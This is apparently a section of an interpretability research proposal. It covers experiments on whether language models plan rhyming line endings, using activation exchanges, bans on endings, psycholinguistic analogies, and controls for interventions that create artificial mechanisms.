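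Scoring with a separate model prevents the tested model's own habits from inflating the score, though two models trained on similar text will share some habits. The scorer should give the probability of the whole word followed by the end of the line, because "light" might otherwise be the start of "light switch". Very unlikely rivals can distort the average. If "flight" had a probability of .0001 instead of .001 after the narrow phrase, the score would rise to 4.46 although nothing about "light" had changed. Using many rivals and checking the result with their median gain would limit this distortion.

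Researchers have to choose the candidate word before they see the line. If they scored how well each line's early words suited the word it ended on, even a model that never plans would do well, because any good predictor's early words tend to suit its endings. They could find the model's most frequent final word in one batch of samples, then score a second batch against that word.

A high score alone would not show that the model had a target, because the topic of the first line may make the same word likely. It is stronger evidence if the score changes when researchers change the model's activations but keep the prompt the same.

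### Exchanging two endings that share a rhyme

For the main intervention, researchers need pairs of first lines that end on the same word, such as "tight", but favour different rhymes. One might suggest "light" and the other "night". The researchers would replace the activations at one line break with those from the other, in both directions, and let the model write the second line. Both prompts have the same rhyme sound, so swapping a representation of the sound alone should change nothing.

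This extends the experiment in which Maar and colleagues steered towards "night" or "light". They reported only how often each word ended the line. The proposed study would also compare the words before the ending, using the change in

log q(light | m) − log q(night | m).

If exchanging the activations changes the ending but not this difference, the model has planned forward without preparing the words in between. Researchers should also exchange activations between two prompts that both favour "light", to measure how much the procedure itself disturbs the line.

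The exchange might carry over a subject, such as lamps or darkness, instead of a word. To check, researchers could write first lines about lamps and first lines about darkness, all ending in "snow" so that neither "light" nor "night" would rhyme. The average difference in the model's activations between the two sets represents the subject, because the shared rhyme sound cancels out. Researchers could add this difference to the activations on the "tight" prompts and, in a separate run, add an equally large difference taken from lines that suggest "light" and "night". If the subject alone prepares the line for "light" just as well, there is no reason to think the model had chosen the word.

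A model may also settle on a word after it has begun the line. To test this, researchers could supply the first three words of the line, as in *Where's the Plan?*, and swap the activations at each word. An effect that appeared only at the third word would suggest that the model settled on its word after the line break.

### Taking endings away

The ban tests hedging more directly because it removes acceptable endings without changing the favourite. It works best when the favourite is strong and a narrow phrase suits a different word. For example, the prompts might strongly favour "night", and the model might be able to continue with either of these phrases.

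| Phrase | light | night | sight | flight | Total, no ban | Total, "sight" and "flight" banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and could not bear the" | .25 | .25 | .20 | .20 | .90 | .50 |
| "and fumbled for the" | .80 | .02 | .02 | .01 | .85 | .82 |

A hedging model, which picks the phrase with the highest total, would switch to "and fumbled for the" under the ban, even though this makes "night", its top choice, much less likely. A model aiming at "night" would keep "and could not bear the", because with or without the ban, "night" has a probability of .25 after that phrase and .02 after the other.

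A model with weighted candidates would also keep the open phrase after the ban if its favourite is strong enough. With 70% of the weight on "night" and 10% on each of the others, the open phrase scores .24 against .10 for the alternative before the ban, and .25 against .12 after it. With equal weights, the model would switch as a hedger does. Strong-favourite prompts therefore distinguish this model from a hedger, which should respond to the ban whether the favourite is strong or weak.

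Researchers could measure the switch by comparing the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of phrases under each prompt. They should first check that the model follows the ban, since a model that ignores it will show no switch, regardless of what it represents. They should also try banning rhymes that would not have made sense in the line, much as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used decoy paths. If the model tracks the acceptable endings, banning a word that was never one of them should not change its phrasing.

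A switch in phrasing would still not show where the model stores information about the allowed endings, because it can attend to the instruction before every word. Swapping the line-break activations between the "second line" and "fourth line" prompts would help locate that information. If the phrasing then matches the prompt that the activations came from, rather than the instruction in the current prompt, the line-break activations carry information about which endings are allowed.

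### The expected results

| At the line break, the model has | When the first line favours an ending only slightly | After exchanging the "light" and "night" activations | After banning rivals of a strong favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| One held target | Nearly every line ends on the same word | The ending changes, and the middle words prepare for the new one | Middle words stay the same |
| Weighted candidates | Several endings, roughly in proportion to their weights | The endings and the middle words shift towards the other prompt's mixture | Middle words change little |
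| A shared constraint | Several endings, with middle words that favour none of them | No change | Middle words stay the same |
| Active preservation of options | Several endings, after phrases that suit many of them | No change, because both prompts allow the same endings | Middle words switch to phrases that suit the remaining endings |

The exchange would also have no effect in a model that ignores the line break and relies only on the first line. Before interpreting a failed exchange, researchers need to show that inserting activations from a different rhyme family at the same position and layer does change the rhyme sound. *Where's the Plan?* has already shown this for Gemma-3-27B.

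### Borrowing from experiments on speakers

Psycholinguists measure how far ahead people plan by distracting them, hurrying them or making a later word harder to find. Each method has a rough counterpart for language models.

A person naming a picture of a cat is slower after hearing "dog". Researchers could try something similar in a model that favours "night" by adding a little of the direction for "light" at the line break. But a distractor usually delays the person without changing the word, whereas the added direction makes "light" more likely. "Night" then loses probability because the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose "night" has .60 and "sight" and "light" have .20 each. If the intervention multiplies the weight of "light" by four, the three become .375, .125 and .50. The probability of "night" has fallen, but it is still three times that of "sight", so nothing suggests that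 "light" competes with "night" in particular. A change in that ratio, or in the middle words, would be more informative.

A deadline limits how much a speaker can prepare, and researchers can similarly limit a model's computation by skipping layers or blocking attention to the line break. When Jacopin skipped the last four layers of Gemma 2 2B, none of ten couplets rhymed. Skipping layers is more like an injury than a deadline, because it removes parts the model always uses, while a hurried speaker can choose to plan less and still produce a good sentence. A gentler method is to add meaningless tokens before the line break, which gives the model more positions at which to compute but also changes the text it reads.

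Psycholinguists make a later word harder to produce by using objects whose names are difficult to choose. Experimenters can similarly make a language model's target word less available by weakening its direction at the line break in small steps. If the model was writing towards that word, the middle words should begin to suit other endings as the direction weakens.

The analogy with human speakers does not extend to timing. A speaker who cannot find a word can wait, but a model runs every token through the same layers, so a difficult ending causes no measurable delay before the first word. Maar and colleagues mention the sceptical argument that a system with constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning. They answer that it could still plan in simpler, heuristic ways, as people do when they speak, and that writing a rhyming line does not require much planning.

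Instead of latency, researchers can record how early in the line an intervention changes the model's predictions. Maar and colleagues used KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and counted any value above 1 as high. In the line that Gemma3 27B began with "Now", steering changed the most probable next word at once, but the divergence passed 1 only later, at a comma. A model that writes out its reasoning does have a variable delay, the number of tokens it writes before answering, but it may state its plan in those tokens.

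### Controls for the interventions

Any large change to a model's activations may alter its output, so researchers need to compare the exchange with other changes of the same size. *Where's the Plan?* replaced activations at the last word of the first line with zeros, or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather. The new rhyme almost never appeared, whereas it appeared in up to 96% of lines when the activations came from the right poem. Hanna and Ameisen changed randomly chosen features, which had similarly little effect. Random directions are an easy test to pass, though, because a model may be insensitive to most of them. A harder test would use the difference in activations between two real prompts that suggest the same ending.

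Researchers should also try a range of intervention strengths and report all of them. The multipliers in different studies are not comparable. Maar and colleagues used 1.5 for average differences between activations, 100 for directions from features and 400 for directions from a probe. In Jacopin's tests, the effect on attention grew steadily with strength and levelled off at about 15. A result that appears only at the highest strength is weaker evidence about the model's normal behaviour than one that grows gradually from small changes. Researchers should choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts and test them on another, to avoid picking a setting that worked by luck.

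Suppressing one word while adding another can hide which change mattered. On one Gemma 2 2B prompt, Jacopin found that adding a word without suppressing the original rhyme changed the most responsive attention head about one-thirteenth as much as doing both. The study should therefore test suppression and addition separately as well as together.

Strong interventions can also produce nonsense. Hanna and Ameisen used another language model to judge coherence and agreed with it on 80 of 100 examples. In most of the disagreements, the model had accepted incoherent text. They also found that it was too unreliable at judging whether a phrase had adapted to the target word, so they judged that themselves. People should likewise check a sample of lines in this experiment, without knowing which intervention produced them. Discarding incoherent lines could bias the comparison if one intervention produces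 more of them, so researchers should report the results with and without them.

A plan may be spread over several positions. Because both first lines end on the same word, researchers can include that word and the comma after it in the exchange without changing the rhyme. If the two poems rhymed differently, the exchange would also replace the rhyme cue.

Finally, the unit of analysis should be the prompt pair, not the line, because even a thousand lines from one pair show little about how the model treats others. When *Where's the Plan?* patched the line break at the best layer, the success rate ranged from 40% to 90% across five prompt pairs. Treating the 100 lines as independent would give a 95% interval about 19 points wide, but the paper resampled whole pairs and got an interval 30 points wide. If other pairs vary as much, narrowing that interval to ±5 points would take about 45 pairs.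 Sampling more lines from the same five would hardly help.

### When an intervention creates the plan

An intervention can make a model write towards a word that would otherwise not be among its options. For example, an intervention made Claude 3.5 Haiku write towards "green" in poems where "green" did not rhyme.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain how this can happen. Many interventions produce activations that never occur in ordinary use. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, although both original points were natural. The change is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network, but it may activate pathways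 that the network never normally uses, and these can produce the output that the researchers expected. Grant and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some features by as much as 15.

One precaution is to check that the altered activations still resemble natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for Gemma 3. Its altered activations pointed in almost the same direction as the originals, and their lengths stayed within about 10%. Changes of similar size one token later had a very different effect, so general disruption could not explain the result.

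However, an intervention can resemble natural activations and still work through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance in every model at identifying the interventions that had succeeded through a hidden pathway. If anything, these interventions looked more natural than the others.

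Liu and Chen propose a test that restricts later neurons to the range they show in ordinary runs with the same output and measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears. When a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, a false success lost more of its effect than a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time, where chance is 50%. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models.

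How often this happens without planted pathways seems to depend on the intervention. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on a subject-verb agreement task. That method trains a direction to produce the desired answer while avoiding the directions that normally carry it. This is a reason to exchange activations from real prompts rather than search for the direction that works best. Even an exchange creates an unusual situation, because it combines a state that favours "night" with a first line that favours "light".

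The proposed study could estimate how much preparation an intervention creates by itself by adding the same difference between "light" and "night" at a line break in ordinary prose, where no rhyme or particular ending is expected. If the next sentence shows as much preparation for "light" as a line of verse does, the couplet result may reflect a general ability to work an added word into a text.

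Researchers could also use the natural variation between prompts, without changing the activations. Some first lines that slightly favour "light" will activate the "light" direction more strongly at the line break than others. If the model uses that direction, the strength of the activation should predict how specifically the middle words lead to "light", even after controlling for what a separate model can predict from the first line. This would only be a correlation, but it couldn't be an artefact of an intervention.
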